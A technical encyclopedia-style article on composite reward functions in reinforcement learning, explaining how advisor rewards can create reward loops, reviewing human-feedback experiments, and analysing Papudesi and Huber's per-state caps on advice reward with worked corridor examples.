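# Limits on advisor rewards in composite reward functions

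## Task reward, advice reward and their sum

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. In the simplest case, a designer fixes one reward in advance, such as 100 points when a robot reaches the kitchen, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some systems add a second reward from an advisor, which can be a person watching the robot, a hand-written program, or another trained model. The advisor gives bonuses and penalties for particular steps along the way, and the agent maximises the sum of the two rewards.

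The advice reward can speed up learning, but it can also keep the agent from completing the task. For example, a robot that earns a bonus for passing through a doorway may go back and forth through it and never reach the kitchen. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the advisor's share of the total reward, and their guarantees differ considerably.

### States, actions and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent picks an action *a* in its current state *s*. It receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 two steps away is worth 81 now.

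Two quantities do most of the work. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from *s* onward if it acts as well as possible. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is what it can expect if it takes *a* first and acts as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, write it out for an arbitrary policy; for the best policy it becomes

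Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), where V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) available in *s*.

The sum runs over all possible next states. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, and a state is worth as much as its best action. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q in every state.

The running example is a corridor of four states, A – B – C – G, with γ = 0.9. The episode ends at the goal, G, which is worth 100, and the moves themselves earn nothing. From A the agent can only go to B, while from B and C it can go either way. Discounting back from the goal gives state values of 0.9 × 100 = 90 for C, 0.9 × 90 = 81 for B, and 0.9 × 81 = 72.9 for A. In B, the action value is 81 for moving forward to C and 0.9 × 72.9 = 65.61 for moving back to A. In C, it is 90 for moving forward and 72.9 for moving back. The optimal policy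 therefore goes straight to G.

The agent usually has to discover these numbers. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate for every state and action and corrects it after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on the latest move.

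### Adding the advisor's reward

The term "composite reward function" comes from Papudesi and Huber (2003), in *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*. They split the reward into a task reward, which is fixed beforehand and defines the task, and a "user reward", which an external advisor can set. The more general name for the second term is advice reward, since the advisor need not be a user or even a person:

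composite reward(s, a) = task reward(s, a) + advice reward(s, a)

For any fixed policy, the expected return, like the reward itself, is the sum of a task part and an advice part. The best policy can't generally be found by optimizing the two parts separately, because the agent maximizes their total and will give up some task reward wherever the advice reward more than makes up for it. This tradeoff causes the problems with advice rewards and accounts for much of their usefulness.

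One reason to add an advice reward is to speed up learning. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, points out that a trial-and-error learner depends on luck to reach the goal the first time, and if the chance of that is arbitrarily small, learning takes arbitrarily long. In the corridor the problem is mild. An agent that starts at A and moves at random needs 9 moves on average to reach G. But the average grows with the square of the distance, so a corridor 100 moves long would take 10,000, and every estimate stays at zero until the first success. Even then the information spreads slowly. The first arrival at G corrects only the estimate for the move from C to G. The move from B to C gets a useful estimate the next time the agent makes it, and the move from A to B gets one later still. A small advice reward for each step forward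 would give the agent useful information on its first crossing.

Lin did much the same thing by hand in his own test world, a 25-by-25 grid with four enemies and fifteen pieces of food. His agent had a limited store of energy and received −1 for dying, 0.4 for each piece of food and 0 otherwise. Lin remarked that the food reward was unnecessary in theory, because an agent that must eat to survive should learn to eat anyway. He included it because earlier rewards should lead to earlier learning, and he chose 0.4 after trying a few values.

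The other reason is that a user may care how the robot does a task, such as which route it takes to the kitchen. Papudesi, Wang and colleagues, in *Integrating User Commands and Autonomous Task Performance in a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2003), trained a wheeled robot to drive to a target and then told it once to pass behind a cubicle that was not on its route. The command changed the advice reward, and the learned route then ran behind the cubicle without further instruction. The researchers argued that putting the command into the reward rather than directly into the policy leaves the agent free to disregard a command that contradicts others, requires too many resources or interferes with the task.

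An instruction must be converted to a number before it can be added to the task reward. Papudesi and Huber keep a running score for each action in each state. If a state offers three actions and the advisor recommends one of them, that action's score rises by 2 and the other two scores fall by 1 each. An advisor who recommends all three equally often therefore leaves every score at zero, which seems right, since such an advisor probably does not know which action is best. Another function turns the score into a reward, positive for recommended actions and negative for discouraged ones.

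The agent only ever receives the sum of the task reward and the advice reward, but Papudesi and Huber separate the two because a designer cannot simply forbid all repetitive behaviour under the total reward. A robot that patrols a building at night, for example, is supposed to keep circling it. Keeping the task reward separate lets the designer allow the circling that the task requires and restrict only the circling that the advice causes.

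### Advice-taking programs before 2003

The idea of instructing a machine is older than modern reinforcement learning. Najar and Chetouani trace it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that one might teach a machine much as one teaches a child. The first concrete proposal was the "advice taker", which McCarthy described in *Programs with Common Sense* (1958). This program would reason with sentences in a formal language, and a person could improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. The advice taker had no rewards, but McCarthy stated the sparse-reward problem decades before Lin. He listed some notion of partial success among the requirements for human-level intelligence, because decisive successes and failures are too rare on hard problems.

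Around 1980 Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues divided advice-taking into five steps: request the advice, translate it into an internal form, make it usable, merge it with what the program already knows, and judge its worth. According to Najar and Chetouani, Hayes-Roth's group built the first advice-taking system, a card-playing program that took its rules and rules of thumb as expressions in the programming language LISP. Papudesi and Huber organised their method around the same five steps, and the limits on the advice reward belong to the last step, judging the advice.

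Reinforcement learners began to take advice in the 1990s. In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992), a teacher proposed actions during the task. Najar and Chetouani classify this as advice through the reward, because the learner received positive reinforcement for the proposed actions. In Clouse's 1996 system, an automated trainer set the reward for following a piece of advice, regardless of the environment's reward. Papudesi and Huber objected that this requires the advisor to choose the reward values, and that badly chosen values can produce unpredictable and possibly incorrect policies.

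Lin's teacher instead demonstrated how to complete an instance of the task, and the agent stored the demonstration and replayed it many times as if it were its own experience. Papudesi and Huber later described these lessons as action sequences with a predetermined reinforcement, which is not quite accurate. In Lin's account, a lesson carries the rewards actually received during the demonstration. The teacher changes what the agent experiences but does not change the reward, which is why Lin could say that the agent learns from bad examples as well as good ones.

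In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) extended work they had begun in 1994. An observer watched the agent and occasionally wrote advice as a short program. Their method inserted the program directly into the neural network that estimated the agent's values, and ordinary learning continued to refine it. Good advice produced statistically significant gains in reward at whatever stage of training the observer gave it.

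In some of these designs, advice enters as a demonstration or as an initial estimate of value. This leaves the definition of success unchanged, so later experience can correct the advice. Christopher Watkins proved that Q-learning with a simple table of values finds the optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and a few weaker conditions hold. The proof does not cover neural networks such as Maclin and Shavlik's. When advice enters as reward, however, it changes the quantity that the agent maximises, and more experience only makes the agent better at maximising the altered quantity.

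### What it means to keep the task

Papudesi and Huber conclude that their advisor has a great deal of freedom to shape the agent's behaviour but cannot prevent it from achieving the overall task. How strong a promise is that? "Still pursuing the task" can mean at least three things:

- **Goal still reached.** The agent gets to the goal eventually, by whatever route.
- **Bounded value loss.** The task return that the agent gives up by maximising the composite reward stays below a stated amount.
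- **Policy invariance.** The set of optimal policies is exactly the same with the advice reward as without it.

Suppose the corridor has a side room D between B and C, so that the agent can go from B to D and from D only to C. The direct move from B to C is worth 81, as before. The route through D takes one more step and is worth 72.9, or 8.1 less. Now suppose the advisor rewards the agent each time it moves from B to D.

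| Advice reward for B → D | What the agent does from A | Task return from A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C, G | 72.9 |
| 10 | A, B, D, C, G | 65.61 |
| 30 | A, B, D, C, B, D, C, … without end | 0 |

With an advice reward of 5, the detour has a composite value of 77.9, below the direct route's 81, so the optimal policy does not change. With an advice reward of 10, the detour's value rises to 82.9 and it becomes the optimal route, so policy invariance fails. The agent still reaches G, but one step late, and loses 7.29, or 10 per cent, of its task return from A. Above 27.1, the agent does better by returning from C to B to collect the advice reward again, which the literature calls a positive loop, and it never reaches G.

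With an advice reward of 10, the value loss is 7.29 at A and 8.1 at B, where the agent chooses the detour. A limit of 8 on the loss would therefore hold for an agent that starts at A but not for one that starts at B, so a useful guarantee has to specify the states it covers.

The loss can be large even when the agent reaches the goal. If twenty rooms in a row replace the single side room, the detour from B takes 22 moves instead of 2, and its task value is about 9.85, against 81 for the direct route. An advice reward of 80 for entering the first room is large enough to make the agent take the detour but too small to make it turn back at C and go round again. The agent always reaches G, but from B it loses nearly 88 per cent of the task return. As the row of rooms gets longer, the loss approaches the full 81.

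Implications in the other direction are more reliable, with some caveats. If the optimal policies are unchanged and the agent finds one of them, its value loss is zero, and in the corridor it reaches G. A bound on value loss also guarantees arrival at G, but only if the bound is smaller than the task's value. At A, where the whole task is worth 72.9, a bound of 80 does not guarantee arrival. Zero loss does not imply policy invariance. If two routes to the goal are equally short, a tiny bonus on one makes the other suboptimal without reducing task return.

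Which meaning to choose depends on the advisor's purpose. An advisor who only wants the agent to learn faster loses nothing under policy invariance, and one family of methods achieves it by setting the advice reward equal to the change in a "potential" assigned to each state. Policy invariance is too strict for an advisor with preferences. The command that sent the robot behind the cubicle was meant to change its optimal policy, and it did. Papudesi and Huber wanted advice both to speed up learning and to express preferences, so they capped the advice reward for each state and action, with the aim that the agent still reaches the goal. In their navigation experiment, the agent took the shortest path to the target when it had no advice, but after a single recommendation it took another path and still reached the target.

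## How feedback creates loops

The best-known loop caused by advice involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They also rewarded it for riding toward the goal, but at first did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to the passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

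The agent had learned what the formula rewarded. A bicycle going in a circle heads toward a distant goal for about half of each lap and away from it for the other half. The agent earned a reward on the first half and lost nothing on the second, so it finished each lap where it started, with a net gain, and could repeat the lap. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted the bicycle to get closer to the goal, but their formula rewarded movement toward the goal, which a bicycle can keep making without ever arriving.

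### When a loop pays

In the corridor A – B – C – G, with γ = 0.9 and a goal worth 100, suppose the advisor pays *u* for each step from A to B and nothing for any other step. An agent in B can go on to the goal, which is worth 81, or it can step back to A and collect *u* again on its return. If it goes back and forth forever, it earns

γu + γ³u + γ⁵u + … = γu / (1 − γ²) ≈ 4.74u

This exceeds 81 once *u* passes 17.1.

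The threshold follows from the effect of a single lap. The lap takes two steps, and that delay reduces the value of the goal from 81 to 65.61, a loss of 15.39. In return, the agent gets *u* one step late, which is worth 0.9*u*. The lap is worthwhile if 0.9*u* is more than 15.39, or *u* is more than 17.1. Afterwards the agent is back in B with the same choice, so if one lap is worthwhile, the next one is too. Except in a tie, an optimal agent therefore either circles forever or doesn't circle at all.

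The same reasoning applies to any loop. Suppose W is the return the agent can get by continuing to the goal, including any advice reward on the way. The agent gains by taking a loop of *n* steps when the loop's discounted net advice reward is more than (1 − γⁿ) · W, the return it loses by arriving *n* steps later.

The threshold depends on which other steps the advisor rewards. If the advisor also rewards the step from B back to A, perhaps because any movement looks like effort, one lap earns 1.9u and the threshold drops to 8.1. An advisor who rewards every step toward G and gives nothing for steps back repeats the mistake from the bicycle example. The direct route then also earns advice reward, which makes the goal more attractive and raises the threshold to 24.1. Above that, the agent goes back and forth between B and C.

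The discount factor matters even more, as these thresholds for *u* show:

| Discount factor | Advisor pays for A → B only | Advisor pays for A → B and B → A | Advisor pays for every step toward G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35.7 | 14.7 | 188 |
| 0.9 | 17.1 | 8.1 | 24.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.97 | 0.98 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a high discount factor loses little by reaching the goal late, so a small bonus is enough to keep it away. At γ = 1, delay does not reduce the goal's value. Any loop with a net gain, however small, then has infinite value, which exceeds any finite reward at the goal.

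Whether the agent loops also depends on where it starts. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 20 for the step from A to B, an agent that starts in B follows the loop, but one that starts in C goes to G, because the goal is worth 90 and going back to join the loop is worth only 85.3. An agent that starts in C joins the loop only if the bonus exceeds 21.1.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses a similar loop for a grid-navigation agent that must turn round before it can go back. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, and the bonus for the step toward the goal is about 0.118. With γ = 0.99, repeating the loop forever is worth 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, which is of the same order as the discounted return for reaching the goal. A bonus much smaller than the goal's value can make looping worthwhile because a six-action delay reduces that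 value by only about 6 per cent.

### Loops caused by penalties

An advisor can also cause circling with penalties alone. Suppose the advisor gives a penalty *p* whenever the agent steps from B to C, perhaps because a robot once hit something there. Going on to the goal from B is now worth 81 − *p*. Going back and forth between A and B brings no reward or penalty, so it is worth 0. If *p* is greater than 81, circling is the better choice.

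The agent goes round only to avoid the penalty. It gains nothing by doing so, so this is not strictly a positive loop, and standing still would work just as well if the corridor allowed it. But the task return is zero, as in a positive loop, and a limit that applies only to bonuses would not prevent it.

A bonus and a penalty that are harmless separately can also combine to create a loop. A bonus of 10 for the step from A to B makes the loop worth 47.4, well below the 81 for going on to the goal. A penalty of 40 for the step from B to C reduces the value of going on to 41, which is still more than the loop is worth without the bonus. With both in place, the loop is worth more than the goal, so the agent circles. An advisor who checks each piece of advice separately would miss this.

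### Do people give feedback like this?

The bicycle's extra reward came from a formula. A person watching a robot might notice the circling and stop rewarding it, or might never reward it at all. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) tested what happens when people supply the reward.

The agents in these experiments received no task reward and maximised whatever reward the trainer gave them. The task existed only in the instructions to the trainer. This makes loops much easier to create. If the corridor had no reward of 100 and the advisor gave *u* for every step toward G, an agent in C would earn *u* by finishing, but at γ = 0.9 it would earn 4.74*u* by going back and forth, so it would circle no matter how small *u* was. It would finish only if its discount factor were below about 0.62. The experiments therefore show whether people's feedback contains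 loops, but not whether those loops would outweigh a task reward.

One reason to expect loops is that people reward more than they punish. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments during the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 trainers from their own earlier studies gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Of the 46, 27 had taught a program to play Tetris, and 19 had taught a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it reached the top of one, the standard mountain car test. The 45 included all eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines a game.

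A surplus of praise doesn't prove a loop exists, since the praise might all be for steps that lead to the goal. So Knox and Stone fitted a model to the feedback of each of the 19 mountain-car trainers to predict the reward that trainer would give for any action in any situation. They then let new agents learn from each fixed model at discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent practised for 4,000 episodes, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

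At γ = 1, all 19 trainer models led to the worst possible performance over the last 500 episodes, with the car using all 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Knox and Stone watched the agents from five of the models at γ = 1, and each agent repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out. These agents also collected more predicted human reward than agents that reached the top of the hill. Some of the agents did well early in training and then got worse, as one would expect if they first learned to climb the hill and later found behavior that brought more reward.

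One weakness of this experiment is that the trainers had originally given their feedback to agents with γ = 0, which consider only the immediate reward. Such an agent can't be drawn into a loop by the prospect of future praise, so its trainer has little reason to avoid feedback that creates one. People might teach differently if they saw the agent circling.

### Training an agent that looks ahead

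To check this, Knox and Stone ran an online experiment in which people trained a simulated robot while it learned from them. The trainers, who came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, had to teach it to find water as fast as possible in a grid of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 moves. Trainers pressed one key to give a reward of 1 and another to give −1, but they did not know the numbers. The robot recalculated its values about forty times during each move, so its behaviour was close to optimal for the feedback it had received so far.

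Each trainer got a robot with one of five discount factors: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. After removing incomplete and unusable sessions, Knox and Stone had 42 trainers, with seven to ten for each discount factor.

The robots did worse as the discount factor rose. The share that reached the water all five times was significantly lower at γ = 1 than at γ = 0 (p = 0.0006), and also lower at 0.9 (p = 0.03). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Each group had too few people to show precisely where performance starts to drop.

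A small grid also lets researchers search a reward model directly for loops. Knox and Stone found at least one positive loop in 35 of the 42 models (83 per cent), which means that those trainers had given feedback that would make an agent with γ = 1 circle forever.

The trainers adapted somewhat. At γ = 0 every trainer gave more reward than punishment, but at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One person with a robot at γ = 0.9 reported that the reward key had little effect and that only punishment worked. But half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded still left a positive loop in their feedback. The seven whose feedback had no loop all gave less than 63 points of reward for every 100 points of punishment.

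At each discount factor, the robots that never found the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any of the robots that did. The trainers' praise was part of the reason these robots failed, rather than a response to better work.

A low discount factor avoids most of these loops, and Knox and Stone recommended one for tasks that end at a goal when human feedback is the only reward. They also pointed out that earlier researchers had usually chosen lower discount factors for human feedback than for programmed rewards, apparently without anyone noticing the pattern. But a low discount factor forces the trainer to micromanage. An agent with γ = 0 learns only which move its trainer likes in each cell, so it can't learn that the water is worth reaching and then work out its own route.

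Another option is to make all feedback negative, so that no loop can have a net gain. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every way of ending the task is a success. A robot that loses reward at every step may prefer to fall down a staircase if that also ends the episode.

### Letting the task continue after the goal

The loops in these experiments are related to what happens at the goal. When the robot reaches the water, the episode ends and the praise stops, so a robot with a generous trainer receives less reward for reaching the goal than for continuing to loop.

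Knox and Stone therefore repeated the online experiment with one change. In the new version, called a continuing task, the robot went straight back to the start when it reached the water and treated this as an ordinary move, so later rewards counted toward the value of reaching the water. After exclusions there were 107 trainers, and the success rates were generally high and about the same at every discount factor below 1. The robots with γ = 0.99, most of which had failed to complete five trips in the first experiment, now had the highest rate of full success.

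The corridor shows why this helps. Suppose again that there is no task reward and the advisor gives a reward of *u* for every step toward G, but arriving at G now puts the agent back in A. An agent that keeps going to the goal receives *u* on every step, for a total of 10u at γ = 0.9. Going back and forth between B and C yields *u* only on every other step, for a total of at most 5.26u, so the intended route has the higher return whatever the size of *u*.

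Letting the episode continue after G does not always prevent circling. If the advisor rewards only the step from A to B and there is no task reward, the agent receives *u* every two steps by circling but only every three steps by going through G, so it still circles. With the original task reward of 100 at each arrival at G, circling is better only if the bonus *u* exceeds 171, compared with 17.1 when the episode ends at G.

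The robots with a high discount factor had also apparently learned where the goal was, while the others mostly had not. Knox and Stone took the robots that had been successful in training and blocked the shortest route just before the water. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9, 1 of 12 at 1, and none below 0.9. A designer who chooses a low discount factor to avoid loops gives up this knowledge of the goal.

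In both versions of the task, the robot recalculated the value of every cell many times per move, which is feasible with 30 cells but not in a large environment. Knox and Stone tested a more realistic planner that mostly updated the values of cells near the robot. In the continuing task with γ = 0.99, robots with this planner needed 272 moves on average to find the water for the first time, compared with 93 for robots that updated every cell. Knox and Stone suspect that praise is again responsible. All values start at zero, so cells where the robot has received some praise look better than cells it has never considered, and the robot keeps returning to the praised cells.

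This can happen in the original corridor too, even with a bonus much too small to make circling optimal. Suppose the bonus for the step from A to B is 1, and a Q-learning agent starts with every estimate at zero. After its first trip from A to B, its estimate for that step is above zero. If it then goes back to A even once, its estimate for going back also rises above zero, while its estimate for going on to C is still zero. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will now circle forever. It would need to try the other direction now and then to find out that the goal is worth far more. So a guarantee about the optimal policy doesn't cover what the agent does while it is learning.

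### Reward as a way of saying "correct"

Ho, Littman and colleagues suggested in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) that people reward actions that lead round in a circle because they use rewards to mean "correct" and punishments to mean "wrong". On this account, people expect the learner to understand these signals and are not trying to offer it something to collect.

The two ways of reading feedback lead to the same behaviour when the learner considers only the present, but to different behaviour when it looks ahead and the feedback contains a positive loop. In an experiment that Ho and colleagues designed around such a loop, people trained a cartoon dog to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. A dog trying to maximise its reward could walk most of the way to the house, cut back through the garden despite the scolding, and then earn praise for walking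 along the path again.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move on the grid. The participants responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, which the researchers coded from −1 to +1. The moves in the loop received a net reward of +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 participants gave them a positive total.

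Ninety-two per cent of participants said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to receiving nothing, so they seem to have thought that dogs look ahead. By their own account, then, a dog that simply collected rewards would have liked the loop. Yet only one participant gave feedback that suited such a learner.

In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog improved until it walked perfectly on the sixth and seventh days, but it went round the loop on the eighth. The average net reward for the loop was +0.67, and 24 of the 37 participants gave it a positive total. The rewards for correct steps shrank as training went on, and Ho and colleagues think some participants were trying to wean the dog off treats.

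Whether a loop like this would outweigh a task reward depends on how a designer converts the feedback into numbers. The loop takes six moves, and delaying the goal by that long reduces its value by about 6 per cent at γ = 0.99 and about 47 per cent at γ = 0.9. If the goal is worth 100 and the best possible feedback counts as 1, the loop's net gain of 1.20 is too small to make an agent circle at either value of γ. If the best feedback counts as 10, the net gain is around 12, which is enough to make an agent circle at γ = 0.99 but not at 0.9.

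The dogs in both experiments followed a script, so no participant ever saw a dog exploit their rewards. Knox and Stone's trainers faced a learner that responded to them, and many of them cut back on praise when it stopped working. This suggests that people can treat feedback as an incentive when they have to, even if they do not begin that way. But most of the trainers still left a loop in their feedback, so it would be unwise to rely on trainers to fix the problem.

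*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) developed the idea into a more general argument that feedback from another person works best when the learner treats it as information about the value of an action, rather than as a reward to maximise. The paper gives the example of a writer whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. After the writer graduates, the mentor stops reading his work and the praise ends. If praise were only a reward, the writer would have no reason to keep writing that way, but we expect him to continue because he has learned that clear writing is good.

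The difference matters because a value already includes later rewards, so it would make no sense for an agent in the corridor to add another 81 to its total each time it moved from B to C. The same is true of an advisor's approval of the step from A to B. If the approval is information, the agent can use it to decide what to do in A, but it gives an agent in B no reason to go back. A composite reward function treats the approval as a reward and adds it to the total each time the agent takes that step.

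Taking feedback as information would not always help the dog. In the first dog experiment, 17 of the 39 participants gave feedback that closely fitted the "correct" or "wrong" reading, but another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Ho and colleagues say that their model does not fully explain this group. Reading these treats as "correct" would not show the dog which way to go, because moves in both directions along the path get about the same approval. A task reward for reaching the house would give the dog a reason to walk towards it.

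## Caps for each state and action

Papudesi and Huber try to prevent loops by putting an upper and a lower cap on the advice reward. Their method computes both caps separately for every action in every state, using the values the agent has learned.

### From recommendations to rewards

The advisor can recommend an action in a particular state. It can also recommend a state, which counts as recommending every action on the path from the agent's current position to that state. Each action has a running score, which Papudesi and Huber call its bias. In a state with *n* actions, a recommendation adds *n* − 1 to the bias of the recommended action and subtracts 1 from each of the others, so recommending every action equally often leaves the biases unchanged.

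An advisor also has no effect in a state with only one action, because *n* − 1 is then zero. State A in the corridor has only one action. To make advice possible there, suppose the agent can also wait in A. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 72.9 = 65.61, less than the 72.9 for going to B, so the optimal policy and state values stay the same.

A weighting function then turns the bias into a reward. In Papudesi and Huber's experiments, an action with a positive bias of *x* received a fraction x/(1 + x) of the upper cap. A bias of 1 gives half of the cap and a bias of 9 gives nine tenths, but no number of recommendations gives all of it. A negative bias brings a penalty of 0.1 per point. This penalty has no built-in limit, so the program stops it at the lower cap.

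The bonuses therefore grow with the value of the task, but the penalties do not. If the goal is worth 100, an advisor in the corridor would have to recommend going back from B about 380 times before the penalty on going forward reached the lower cap. If the goal were worth 1, it would take only four recommendations.

The algorithm loops repeatedly over all pairs of states and actions. For each pair, it calculates the advice reward from the current bias and values, and moves the stored advice reward part of the way toward that result. It then adds the task reward and updates the Q-value. An action can succeed, which earns the composite reward and leads to the intended state, or it can fail, which earns nothing and leaves the agent where it was. The new Q-value averages these two outcomes, weighted by a probability of success that the agent estimates as it explores.

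### The upper cap

Papudesi and Huber start with a loop between two states. Suppose the state closer to the goal is *n* steps from it and therefore worth γⁿR, where R is the reward at the goal. The advisor pays *u* for the step into this state from its neighbour. An agent that goes back to the neighbour in order to collect *u* can expect γ(u + γⁿ⁺¹R). For this to be less than the γⁿR from going on to the goal, the bonus must satisfy

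u < (1 − γ²) · γⁿ⁻¹ · R

For the step from A to B, *n* is 2 and the cap is 0.19 × 0.9 × 100 = 17.1, the same as the threshold at which the loop becomes worthwhile.

This simple cap is correct only if the advisor rewards nothing else. An advisor who pays 10 for the step from A to B and another 10 for the step back keeps both bonuses below 17.1, but a lap then earns 19 and costs only 15.39. For the general case, Papudesi and Huber give a different cap:

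advice reward(s, a) < (1 − γ) · Q(s, a) − task reward(s, a)

Here Q is the value under the composite reward, so it already includes the advice. The original derivation is in Papudesi's unpublished 2002 master's thesis. The derivation below is reconstructed from the printed formula.

Write r for the composite reward of the action. Moving the task reward to the left-hand side turns the cap into r < (1 − γ) · Q(s, a). If the action always leads to the same next state s′, the Bellman equation gives Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′), and therefore r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′). Substituting this into the cap gives

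Q(s, a) − γV(s′) < Q(s, a) − γQ(s, a), which simplifies to Q(s, a) < V(s′).

An optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and for that action Q(s, a) equals V(s). So V(s) < V(s′), and every step leads to a state with a higher value. Because the value always rises, the agent can never return to a state it has left. With finitely many states, it must eventually reach the goal.

In the corridor, a bonus of *u* makes the step from A to B worth u + 72.9. That total must stay below the value of B, which is 81, so the general cap on *u* is 8.1. One recommendation brings the bonus to about 3.8 once the values settle, and nine bring it to 7.2.

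The cap of 8.1 is also the threshold at which circling becomes worthwhile when the advisor rewards both directions between A and B, because the inequality is equivalent to r/(1 − γ) < V(s′), where r/(1 − γ) is the value of collecting r on every step forever. The cap therefore allows for the possibility that every step of a loop earns as much as this one. It is safe when the advisor rewards many steps, but stricter than necessary when the advisor rewards only one. A bonus on A → B alone could be twice as large without causing a loop.

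### The lower cap

An agent can also circle to avoid a penalty, and the upper cap alone does not prevent this. A step with no task reward and no advice satisfies the upper cap only if 0 < (1 − γ) · Q(s, a), so its value must be positive. If penalties elsewhere lower that value to zero, the agent may start circling, and the step has no bonus for the program to reduce.

The lower cap is meant to keep the values positive. The exact condition for a positive Q-value in a deterministic world is

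advice reward(s, a) > −γV(s′) − task reward(s, a)

Papudesi and Huber give a slightly different condition, which replaces γV(s′) with the highest Q-value in the current state, V(s). In their experiments, they used the highest Q-value among the *other* actions in the state.

Before the advisor gives any penalty, the exact and printed conditions both allow a penalty of just under 81 on the step from B to C, and the experimental version allows 65.6. But a penalty on that step lowers V(B), which tightens the caps that depend on it. Once the values have settled, the printed condition allows up to 40.5 and the experimental version up to 36.2, while the exact condition still allows 81.

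The printed condition is thus stricter than necessary here, but it keeps every state value positive if the settled values satisfy it everywhere. Suppose the lowest state value, *m*, were zero or negative. The best action in that state would earn a composite reward of more than −*m* and lead to states worth at least *m*. So *m* would be greater than −*m* + γ*m*, which is possible only if *m* is positive.

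The caps can conflict when the task itself has negative rewards. Suppose every move gives a reward of −1, and the agent is in a much longer corridor, 30 moves from a goal worth 100. Its position is worth about −5.3, but it should still head for the goal, because moving around forever would be worth −10. The printed lower cap requires an advice reward above 6.3, and the upper cap requires one below 0.5, so no advice reward satisfies both, not even zero.

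Under the experimental formula, going back earns a bonus here even when the advisor recommends going forward. Going back gets a negative bias and should receive a penalty of 0.1, but the program keeps the advice reward at or above the lower cap, which is now positive. The bonus settles at about 2 if the updates are small, which is enough to make the agent go back and forth forever. Papudesi and Huber's experiments would not have revealed this because their navigation task had a reward only at the end.

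### Caps that depend on learned values

Each cap depends on a value that changes with the advice, which can make the caps unstable. Suppose the advisor strongly discourages the step from B to C, and the program applies the printed lower cap in full and then recalculates all the values. The penalty goes to 81, so B becomes worth 0. The cap then allows no penalty, so B is worth 81 again, and the cycle repeats. Papudesi and Huber note that gradual updates are essential to avoid oscillation. With small updates, the penalty in this example settles at 40.5.

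Bonuses cause fewer convergence problems. If an action earns a fraction *w* of its upper cap, each full update multiplies the largest error in the Q-values by at most γ + w(1 − γ). This bound is less than 1 for any *w* below 1, so the values converge. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.95 after one point of bias and 0.99 after nine. An often-recommended action may therefore take about as long to learn as it would with a discount factor of 0.99.

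The method in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem with a different kind of reward. It multiplies the learner's current estimate of each state's value by a scale η, then gives the learner a reward equal to the discounted change in this number from one state to the next. The convergence proof requires η to lie between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The upper end is about 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. But in tests on 40 Atari games, the method worked best overall with a scale of about 2, where the proof doesn't apply for any discount factor.

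Papudesi and Huber's upper cap also shrinks as γ approaches 1. On the step from A to B, it is only 0.98 at γ = 0.99. Delay also loses the agent less value as γ rises, so the smaller cap is less restrictive than it looks. Without a task reward on the step, the cap is (1 − γ)V(s′), which is what the agent would lose by reaching s′ one step later. A bonus can therefore make up for just under one step of delay at any discount factor below 1. But value estimates must be more accurate at high discount factors, since an error of 1 in a value near 100 is as large as the entire cap when γ = 0.99.

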